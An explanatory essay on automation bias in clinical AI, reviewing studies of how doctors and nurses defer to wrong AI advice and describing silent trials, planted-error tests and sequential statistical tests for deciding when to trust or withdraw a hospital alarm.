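The term "automation bias" comes from aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work of navigating and spotting faults. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes it as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of checking carefully. In the study, pilots of computerized aircraft flew simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Some pilots later "remembered" seeing instrument readings that would have confirmed the computer's report, although those readings had not been there. Asking staff whether they checked is therefore a poor way to find out.

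In one experiment, 80 students used a basic flight simulator, some with a computer aid and some with only the instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the students with the aid had far lower response rates than those without it. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* also compared performance on identical events with and without an aid. It concludes that the aid caused the omission errors, since people without one made fewer of them. But people with the aid did slightly better on the events it handled correctly.

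### Other reasons people stop checking

A lucky run can lead to automation bias, because a nurse who has seen ten correct flags in a row may stop looking for mistakes. But a nurse who distrusts the alarm may also follow it because they are busy or don't want to explain to a senior doctor why they ignored it. Checking may also be slow. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify. A fair record of the alarm's predictions would correct trust inflated by luck, but it wouldn't give nurses more time to check.

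Not checking can even be reasonable. A check is worth making if

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check.

If the advice is wrong one time in 50 and a ten-minute check reveals half the errors, staff will spend about 17 hours checking for each error they catch. A hospital might think that worthwhile if the error could kill someone, but a busy nurse who has never seen the system make a mistake probably won't. As a result, people may supervise the most accurate systems least.

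### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known medical experiment on automation bias used a fake AI so that the researchers could decide when it was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The fake AI suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023).

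| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

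All three groups also rejected some good advice, since they were wrong about roughly one image in five when the suggestion was right. If the percentages in the table hold for the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. The less experienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion, which would have scored 70%.

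The study cannot show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed to the radiologists' deference, because every radiologist saw them. Those suggestions were in effect a lucky run, since a system that is right 70% of the time gets ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. But the radiologists might have deferred just as much to the first suggestion they saw.

To test whether early success makes readers miss an AI's later errors, researchers could randomly assign half the readers to see only correct predictions at first and the other half to see a mix of correct and incorrect ones. Everyone would then see the same errors. Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in total, and the inexperienced ones' scores on misleading cases had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With that much variation, a study would need about 31 readers in each group for an 80% chance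 of detecting a ten-point effect.

Their experiment also lacked a round without suggestions, so some of the misleading mammograms may just have been hard. A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 included such a round. Ten readers first interpreted 60 mammograms alone, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the tool missed the cancer in 14 cases. The readers typically caught 71% of those cancers when reading alone, but only 39% with the AI.

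Those are omission errors, and the readers resisted commission errors much better. In 14 healthy cases the tool marked something harmless. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these women alone and 39% with the AI, so the false marks seem to have made them less suspicious. In one example, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman before they saw the AI's marks, and only two did afterwards. The tool had given its marks scores of 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

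Eye-tracking data suggest why readers overlooked the cancers that the AI had missed. When the AI marked nothing on a cancer, readers paused slightly less often (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47) and for slightly less time. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience with AI and that the study tested only one company's software. The round with AI also always came second, and two-thirds of the test mammograms showed cancer, far more than in real screening.

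*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial of real screening that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to be screened with or without AI support. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group. As in the laboratory, readers may still have missed some cancers because the AI didn't flag them, but it must have helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss. A hospital can't tell from a trial's overall result how many such cancers its own readers are missing.

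### Trials with chatbots and diagnostic assistants

Knowing about AI's weaknesses does not fully protect doctors from its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate an AI's answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

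The doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points before adjustment.

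The trial had no group without the course, so the course may have helped. It also had no group without AI, so the doctors given flawed advice might have done just as badly without it. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without AI advice.

Later results are more mixed. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors'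 first diagnoses matched it, compared with 38.8% when they couldn't see it. That 17-point gap could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a serious problem. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among the researchers' affiliations.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a null result from a randomized trial in real clinics that looked for signs of doctors copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and their tests, diagnoses and treatment plans did not differ detectably. This is weak evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught an error, because the researchers hadn't planted any.

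Trainees look most at risk. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a program that highlights possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the program was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. The published percentages imply only four such decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. But *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), which describes a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that further training was strongly protective, as did Dratsch and colleagues.

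Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that looked only for automation bias would have missed this failure, which was the larger problem in that trial.

### Counting changes of mind

The simplest measure of reliance, how often people's answers agree with the system's, is misleading because people often reach the same answers for their own reasons. In the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors who saw the assistant's wrong suggestions matched them 56% of the time, but doctors who never saw them still matched them 39% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the first group would have attributed all 56% to the assistant.

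A better method, used in the speed-dating experiment, is to record each person's judgment before and after they see the advice. The advice can only have changed the person's mind where their first judgment differed from it. Among those cases, the overseer separately counts the switches to advice that was right and to advice that was wrong.

Suppose the ward has 100 saved cases, and an alarm is right about 80 of them. Each of two nurses judges the cases alone and gets 70 right. Each disagrees with the alarm 24 times when it is right and 14 times when it is wrong. The table shows how the nurses might respond to the alarm, alongside people who always or never follow it.

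| | Switched to right advice (out of 24) | Switched to wrong advice (out of 14) | Final answers matching the alarm | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 12 | 7 | 81 | 75 |
| Nurse B | 18 | 1 | 81 | 87 |
| Always follows | 24 | 14 | 100 | 80 |
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 62 | 70 |

Both nurses agree with the alarm 81 times, but nurse A accepts half of everything, right or wrong, and ends up less accurate than the alarm alone. Nurse B can tell good advice from bad and beats both the alarm and their own first judgment. The number of correct final answers is

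correct first answers + switches to right advice − switches to wrong advice.

Real people usually fall between the two nurses. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports an experiment in which 131 people sorted images into two categories, first alone and then with a simulated AI. When the AI contradicted their earlier answer, they switched to its answer 74% of the time if it was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong. (The paper's table reverses the columns for switching and not switching, as its other counts make clear.) The two sessions were at least a day apart, so people would have changed some of those answers anyway.

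Asking for both answers within the same minute avoids most of that noise. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, and recorded their answers immediately before and after they saw an AI's suggestion. When the AI agreed with them, they changed their answer less than 1% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI, which was right 73% of the time.

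Recording a first judgment can change how people treat the advice, and nurses don't usually record one in practice. The ward can randomly assign some staff to see the alarm's output immediately and compare their final accuracy with that of staff who record a judgment first. A third group should judge the cases without the alarm. If this group also misses an error, the case was difficult and the alarm didn't cause the miss.

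Questionnaires about trust can't replace these counts, because nurse A and nurse B could both report "moderate trust". In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), radiographers and students looked for injuries in X-rays with the help of an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Their trust in it sensibly fell over the course of the study, but it still made them less accurate when it was wrong. The clinicians in Leroy and colleagues' study were highly confident whether or not the program had misled them.

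Counting switches also has limits. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that trust, reliance, acceptance and even accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to capture when clinicians find an AI useful. For example, a nurse might use the alarm only to decide whom to visit first, without changing their mind about who is ill. The ward should therefore test the decision that staff use the alarm to make.

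### What safeguards do to good and bad advice

The easiest safeguard to add is a warning. Peters and Scharlau told half of their participants to stay cautious, to trust their intuition about possible errors and to decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. The researchers scored participants on how well they told the two categories apart, with zero for guessing and higher scores for better performance.

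With the AI's help, the warned group improved by 0.85 points and the other group by 0.89, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Warned participants gained 0.13 points less from correct advice, and that difference was probably real. They may also have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but the evidence for that was weak. The warning was mild, since everyone had also been told that the AI was very good. A warning also gave students little protection in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues.

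Training has worked better, at least against commission errors. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught simulator crews about automation bias, the crews followed fewer wrong instructions from the computer but overlooked just as many problems that it failed to report. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. A hospital therefore can't assume that two nurses will catch what one would miss, especially if both are looking at the same alarm.

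Another popular proposal, which Dratsch recommends, is to hold people accountable for their decisions. In the cockpit study, however, pilots whom the researchers held accountable did not perform significantly better. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful people, so it isn't clear that a hospital policy can produce the same feeling.

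Explanations help only if people read them and can judge them. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the AI's explanations, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted the AI's suggestion. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 45% of cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can make wrong advice more convincing. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, even doctors deferred strongly to a language model's explanation if they saw it before forming their own opinion.

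It therefore seems wise to have people judge first. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this in three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one version, they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own first answer. They became less likely to follow the AI and more confident in rejecting its errors, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. When people could instead request advice, they were more likely to follow it if they had asked for it. None of the versions that delayed the AI's advice significantly changed overall accuracy.

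Because the AI was so accurate, any safeguard that encourages doubt was unlikely to help. Suppose a person working alone judges 75% of the photographs correctly. In 1,000 pairs, that person will disagree with the AI about 231 times when it is right and 56 times when it is wrong. A safeguard that makes people reject the AI's advice in an extra 10% of both kinds of disagreement would prevent about six errors and cause about 23. To improve accuracy, it would have to be at least four times as effective against wrong advice as against right advice.

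Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but on a ward some are more harmful than others. A patient could die if staff doubt a correct flag, whereas checking a patient the system didn't flag takes only a nurse's visit. A ward might therefore want staff to respond readily to flags but put little trust in the absence of one. The mammogram readers did the reverse, dismissing many of the AI's false marks but becoming less vigilant when it marked nothing.

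Showing the AI's confidence could in principle help overseers doubt only the predictions that warrant it. A nurse could follow a 95% prediction and check a 55% one more closely. Dratsch suggests confidence displays as a safeguard, but experiments so far give limited support. Kokje and colleagues showed some participants how similar the AI judged the two faces to be, and this was no more helpful overall than a plain answer. It did reduce reliance on wrong advice when people had to request the rating. Rainey and colleagues displayed the AI's confidence as a percentage, and the AI still misled people when it was wrong. A display can only work if the numbers are well calibrated, because an error shown at 95% will probably persuade more people than an error with no number.

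### Inserting known errors

An overseer can plant mistakes to measure directly whether staff catch them. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that the weapon was not real.

A ward could test its staff in a similar way with false flags, although each one would take a nurse away from other patients until the system revealed the test. Hiding a real flag would be too dangerous, so the ward should use saved records or simulated patients to test whether staff catch omission errors. It can remove the flag from a case whose readings clearly show trouble and see whether they notice. The ward needs both tests, because staff who catch every false flag may still assume that a patient without a flag is fine.

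The planted mistakes should resemble ones the alarm could make, such as flagging a patient because of someone else's blood test or staying silent after a sensor fails. Clinicians outside the test should first confirm that the evidence in each record contradicts the alarm. Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction shows the problem with an unrealistic test. The AI's suggestion always matched the participant's own first answer, which was correct, so participants had little reason to read the explanation. We therefore can't infer much from their missing the instruction about whether they would have noticed a harmful error.

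Planted errors should also be rare. The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' later cases and in half of the cases shown to Qazi and colleagues' misled group. People who see that many errors may become more watchful than staff who see one a month. The ward could spread its tests over several months without announcing the dates, but it should tell staff that tests will happen so that a planted error doesn't feel like a trap.

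A few tests can't establish much. Even if staff catch all ten planted errors, they could still miss up to about a quarter of such errors in the long run. If they catch 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The result is more informative when compared with that of colleagues who judged the same records without the alarm. If those colleagues noticed 18 of the 20 problems, the alarm is probably making staff less observant.

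Staff should learn the correct answer soon after each test, because they may not work it out from patients' outcomes. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which doctors overlooked an AI's classification errors. In one, patients healed just as often without the treatment as with it, but the doctors did not notice that it was useless. They did no better than laypeople had in an earlier study.

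The ward should repeat the tests, because both the alarm and the staff can change. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced readers who are used to software performing well might overlook a change after an update. Skills can also fade. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This comparison can't prove that the AI caused the decline. But if it did, a nurse who could spot the alarm's mistakes in its first month may miss them a year later.

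## Running a silent trial and deciding when to extend trust

A silent trial tests a predictor on live cases while hiding its predictions from the people who make the decisions. For example, staff on a hospital ward treat patients as usual while a computer records the alerts they would have received. Nobody acts on the hidden alerts, so they can't affect the patients' outcomes.

### Planning and running the trial

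The ward first freezes the alarm, which means that the supplier agrees not to change the model, its settings or its threshold until the trial ends. The ward then writes a plan and gives a dated copy to someone outside the hospital, so that nobody can adjust it once outcomes arrive. For example:

> The trial covers version 2.3 and the next 2,000 adult patients who qualify under the resolution rule. The baseline is the ward's current risk score, set to flag the same number of patients. The alarm passes if at least one flag in ten is a hit and it catches at least ten more deteriorating patients than the baseline does. Otherwise it fails.

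If 5% of patients deteriorate, a trial of 2,000 patients will include about 100 who do. That is enough to estimate the share of deteriorating patients the alarm catches, to within about ten percentage points. At 50 new patients a day, the trial takes 40 days. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the system predicts.

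The alarm has to run on the hospital's live data, including late lab results and missing readings, because it will have to handle them when it is in use. Nurses, doctors and anyone who judges outcomes must not see its predictions. A technician who treats no patients can check that the computer is saving the predictions, but shouldn't compare them with outcomes.

After the last patient's 24 hours end, a clerk matches the predictions to the outcomes, and the ward applies the plan as written. The random alarm would flag about 400 patients and be right about 20 times, so it would fail. If an alarm passes, the ward starts a small trial in which staff see the flags. If an alarm fails, the supplier can revise it, but the ward has to test the new version on new patients.

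### Two silent trials in children's hospitals

A recent trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia followed most of these steps. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that estimates every 30 minutes whether a child in intensive care is about to deteriorate critically, for example by needing resuscitation. From January to April 2026, the model ran on live records of 1,005 patients, and staff saw none of its alerts. The researchers had fixed the alert threshold beforehand, using older data. They compared the model with the hospital's existing rule-based warning tool and with staff meetings held every 12 hours to identify high-risk patients.

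| | Hidden model | Existing tool | Staff meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical events caught 1 to 24 hours ahead | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Alerts followed by an event in that time | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Average alerts per patient per day | 0.21 | 0.12 | Not given |

The model caught 80% of events in the older data and 73% of the 99 events in the trial. With so few events, the 95% interval around 73% runs from 64% to 81%, so the drop could be due to chance.

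The model's advantage over the existing tool is harder to interpret. It caught almost twice as many events, but it also raised almost twice as many alerts. A fairer comparison would raise the model's threshold until both systems gave the same number of alerts. Staff were also using the meetings to plan care. If they prevented some of the events they foresaw there, the record would omit those events and make the meetings look worse than they were. In addition, 335 of the model's 550 inputs concerned medication, so some alerts may have followed doctors' own suspicions. Hiding the alerts does not prevent this. A version with only 12 inputs caught 69% of events, so it would have made a demanding baseline.

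An earlier trial, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, uncovered a fault that tests on old data had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. Its ranking score was 90% on images held back from the original data. In the silent trial, run in 2020, the score fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The model classified all 523 kidneys as blocked, although 387 were not.

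The researchers first suspected that the new patients were too different, since they were younger and more of the blockages were on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the score only to 51%. But the original images had been JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs before giving them to the model, the score rose to 85%.

That 85% did not come from a fair test, because the researchers had found the fix by experimenting on the same kidneys. They therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial with 711 new kidneys, in which it scored 91%. It caught 97% of the blockages but still wrongly flagged 46% of the kidneys without one.

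Falls in performance seem to be common, though usually smaller. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports that a system for finding drug side effects in doctors' notes did worse in a three-month silent trial than on older notes. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of medical AI after development and reports that strong early results often did not last, although one system's performance stayed stable while researchers hid its output from clinicians. It also cites a review in which Tikhomirov and colleagues found that researchers use different names for silent trials, report them inconsistently and have no formal guidance for running them.

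Many systems may reach hospitals without any such test. HealthDay (2026) reports that a study of 1,357 AI medical devices authorized in the United States linked only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial. Hospitals may have run silent trials without registering them, so the share of devices tested this way is probably higher.

### Why checking every day manufactures success

A silent trial can still mislead if the overseer keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Suppose an overseer plans to judge a system after 37 yes-or-no predictions, but instead checks after each one and stops as soon as random guessing would have had less than a 5% chance of doing at least as well by that point. Five correct out of five would be enough to stop, as would seven out of eight or nine out of eleven.

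A guesser gets the first five right 3.1% of the time. Another 2.0% of guessers miss that chance but get seven out of the first eight. The total keeps growing:

| Predictions so far | Guessers that have passed at some point |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 18 | 10% |
| 37 | 14% |

If the trial had no end date, every guesser would pass eventually. Even an honest manager gives a guesser extra chances by ending a promising trial early and giving a disappointing one another month.

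Choe and Ramdas (2021) explain in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* that an ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. Someone who wants to check the results repeatedly needs a sequence of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

### A test that allows repeated looks

For yes-or-no predictions, a simple test gives that kind of protection. The overseer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.4 after each correct prediction and by 0.6 after each error. If the score ever reaches 20, the overseer concludes that the system is not guessing. Five correct predictions in a row raise the score to only 1.4⁵, or 5.4, but nine raise it to 20.7. If the system makes one error along the way, it needs 11 correct predictions.

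The score works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and always bets 40% of what they have, at even odds, that the next prediction will be right. If the system is guessing, the bets are fair:

½ × 1.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.

The gambler can't expect to make money from fair bets, even by choosing when to stop. If they planned to stop at $20 and got there more than 5% of the time, they would end up with more than the $1 they started with on average, because 5% of $20 is $1. A guessing system therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the overseer looks. This is a case of Ville's inequality, on which Choe and Ramdas build their methods.

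To find out how long a good system takes, it helps to use logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. If a system is right 70% of the time, the logarithm of its score grows on average by

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

per prediction. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 36 predictions. Luck makes the number vary a lot. About 64% of such systems pass within 37 predictions, compared with the 80% that would pass a single test planned for that number. The overseer gives up some power in return for being able to look at any time.

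The multipliers have to suit the skill the overseer hopes to find. With 1.4 and 0.6, the score of a system that is right 60% of the time tends to shrink slightly. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would detect that system after about 150 predictions. In general, they are

correct: claimed accuracy ÷ accuracy of guessing

wrong: (1 − claimed accuracy) ÷ (1 − accuracy of guessing).

The overseer has to choose them before the trial starts. Each prediction must also be an independent test, so hourly predictions about the same patient shouldn't count separately.

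The ward can use the same formulas for the alarm's flags. If 5% of patients deteriorate and the supplier promises that 15% of flags will be hits, each hit multiplies the score by 3 and each false alarm by about 0.895. An alarm with the promised hit rate will pass after about 50 flags on average. But the test assumes the 5% deterioration rate holds. If a flu outbreak raised that rate to 8%, even a random alarm's score would grow by about 6% per flag on average, and the 5% guarantee would no longer apply.

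To avoid this problem, the ward can pair each flagged patient with an unflagged one, chosen at random from the same day, and count only pairs in which exactly one of the two deteriorates. If flags are random, the flagged patient deteriorates in half of those pairs, whatever the base rate, so the ward can use 1.4 and 0.6 again. The supplier's alarm would need about 80 flags to pass this version of the test.

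Passing shows only that a system isn't guessing, and its record at that point makes it look better than it is. If a system that is right 70% of the time passes within 37 predictions, it will have been right more than 70% of the time up to that point. The ward should therefore run the trial on all 2,000 planned patients before estimating the system's accuracy.

Choe and Ramdas developed methods for the harder problem of comparing two forecasters who give probabilities. The methods track the average difference between the two forecasters' scores without assuming that the events are independent or that either forecaster's skill stays constant. In an example with 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, betting odds were more accurate on average than forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, but the difference took about 10,000 games to become clear. A ward that compares two good risk scores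 may also have to wait a long time to learn which is more accurate.

### Letting staff see the predictions

A silent trial can't show what staff will do with the alarm. They may ignore it, follow its mistakes or lose time to visits that turn up nothing.

Even the technical results can change when the alerts become visible, because hospitals often mute repeat alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting made Epic's sepsis model almost useless. They suggest that patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, and that muting after it can hide a later alert that would have come in time to help. A silent trial should apply the same muting rules that staff will use. Tweedy and colleagues did this by blocking further alerts for 12 hours after each one.

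The next stage is a small supervised trial. One team on the ward sees the flags, keeps doing its usual checks, and records how it responded to each flag and why. A senior clinician reviews the responses every day and can switch the display off. The ward can also insert known errors. If a problem affects one flag in 20, the team has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 59 flags. Collecting that many would take about two months with the selective alarm, which raises roughly one flag a day.

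DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for this stage. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts contributed to the consensus behind it, and it focuses on a system's usefulness to clinicians, its safety, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist of 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. For instance, researchers should state who will use the system, for which patients, and how it will fit into their care.

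DECIDE-AI lists what researchers should report but sets no pass mark, so the ward has to decide in advance what would stop the trial. It might stop if staff overlook two seriously ill patients because the alarm didn't flag them, or if visits to flagged patients delay other urgent care.

After the silent trial, only a randomized trial can show whether patients do better with the alarm. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends this order for AI that helps doctors choose heart drugs, with tests on old and outside data beforehand and continued monitoring afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* warns against waiting until accuracy is settled to study how clinicians use predictions. A hospital can follow both recommendations by testing staff on saved cases while the silent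 trial is still running.

### Rules for keeping and withdrawing trust

Good results justify trust only for the kinds of patients and decisions that the trials covered. If the ward tested the alarm on adults to decide whom a nurse should visit, it has no evidence that the alarm works for children or that a patient without a flag can safely go home. Even among the kinds of patients tested, the alarm may work less well for some groups. In the Philadelphia trial, the events that the model missed happened a median of 25 hours after the child arrived in intensive care, compared with 151 hours for those it caught. Staff there should be especially careful not to assume that a new arrival is safe because the model hasn't flagged them.

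When the supplier releases a new version, the ward can keep showing staff the old one while running the new one silently. Staff will be responding to the old version's flags, so neither record will be a pure test of prediction, but the ward can compare the two versions on the same patients. It should also be able to switch back. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, which discusses AI in women's reproductive health, recommends agreeing on procedures for this in advance and suspending a system if its inputs are missing or its performance falls outside set limits.

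The ward should write down those limits before it starts using the alarm:

| What happens | What the ward does |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Runs the new version silently and starts a new record |
| A patient's key readings are missing | Shows "no prediction" instead of no flag |
| The number of flags doubles within a week | Reruns the saved cases to look for a fault |
| The withdrawal test reaches 20 | Stops using the alarm until someone finds the cause |

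The withdrawal test reverses the test for skill. Suppose that half of the selective alarm's flags in the supervised trial were correct, meaning that the patient deteriorated or needed urgent treatment within a day. After the trial, each correct flag multiplies the score by 0.5 and each incorrect flag multiplies it by 1.5. As long as at least half of the flags are still correct, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the share falls to a quarter, the score will typically reach 20 after about 23 flags, or a little over three weeks.

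The ward should restart this score at 1 every three months. Otherwise, a year of good results could push the score so close to zero that a later decline would take months to show. With these restarts, the ward can expect to withdraw a good alarm by mistake at most about once in five years.

Reaching 20 doesn't prove that the model has got worse, because nurses may be preventing the problems it predicts. The ward should look for the cause before it replaces the alarm. It should also keep its old risk score running and make sure that staff still know how to use it. Otherwise, the ward may be unable to withdraw the alarm safely.

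### Rare disasters, slow outcomes and urgent needs

Some events are too rare for a silent trial to show whether a system catches them. If an emergency happens to one patient in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 patients has an 82% chance of containing no cases. Showing that the system misses fewer than 5% of these emergencies would take 59 cases, which means about 590,000 patients. Hospitals can pool their records and test the system on old or simulated emergencies, but those may not resemble the next real one.

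A short trial can still measure how many false alarms the system raises. If there are few, the hospital may reasonably use it as an extra warning. But the hospital should not remove any existing safeguard on the grounds that the system has raised no alarm, since nobody has shown that it raises one whenever there is danger.

Other outcomes are common but slow to appear. If a system predicts who will develop cancer within five years, the supplier will probably have replaced the model before anyone can score it. *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials can measure an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters, such as a suspicious growth on the next scan. But a system may be good at predicting growths that are harmless. The hospital should therefore keep the original predictions and score them again when the later outcomes arrive, even if it has stopped using that version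 of the model.

The decision is hardest when the system might save lives while the hospital is still testing it. Suppose the selective alarm would prevent eight deteriorations per thousand patients. A silent trial of 2,000 patients would then allow 16 preventable deteriorations. If the ward's staff think there is a one-in-four chance that the alarm is that good, the expected number of preventable deteriorations during the trial is four. They have to weigh these against the harm a bad alarm could do by sending nurses to the wrong beds.

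Repeated looks reduce the harm from waiting, because the best systems pass soonest. With the multipliers for a promised 15% hit rate, the selective alarm would pass after about seven flags on average, or about a week. If it really is that good, a week's delay would lead to about three preventable deteriorations instead of 16. The ward could then skip the rest of the silent trial and start a randomized one, in which half the patients benefit immediately. It would have a less precise estimate of the alarm's accuracy but would soon learn whether the alarm helps.

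If the system has already done well in randomized trials at similar hospitals, even a silent trial may take too long. The hospital could check for a few days that its live data reach the system correctly, then introduce it ward by ward in a random order. Every ward would eventually get the system, and the wards still waiting would provide a comparison. An urgent need alone doesn't justify skipping the tests, because a system that doesn't work won't save anyone.

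### What EU law requires

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The article emphasizes this for systems that give information or recommendations to people who make the decisions, as the hospital alarm does.

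The experiments with warnings and with trained doctors suggest that being aware of the bias is a weak safeguard. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers catch mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses too much on providers to properly address how a system's design and setting cause the bias. It also discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce.

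For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border uses.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all these duties from 2 August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product laws already give equal protection, and it can limit the oversight duty in those cases.

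A supplier that sells the first unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.
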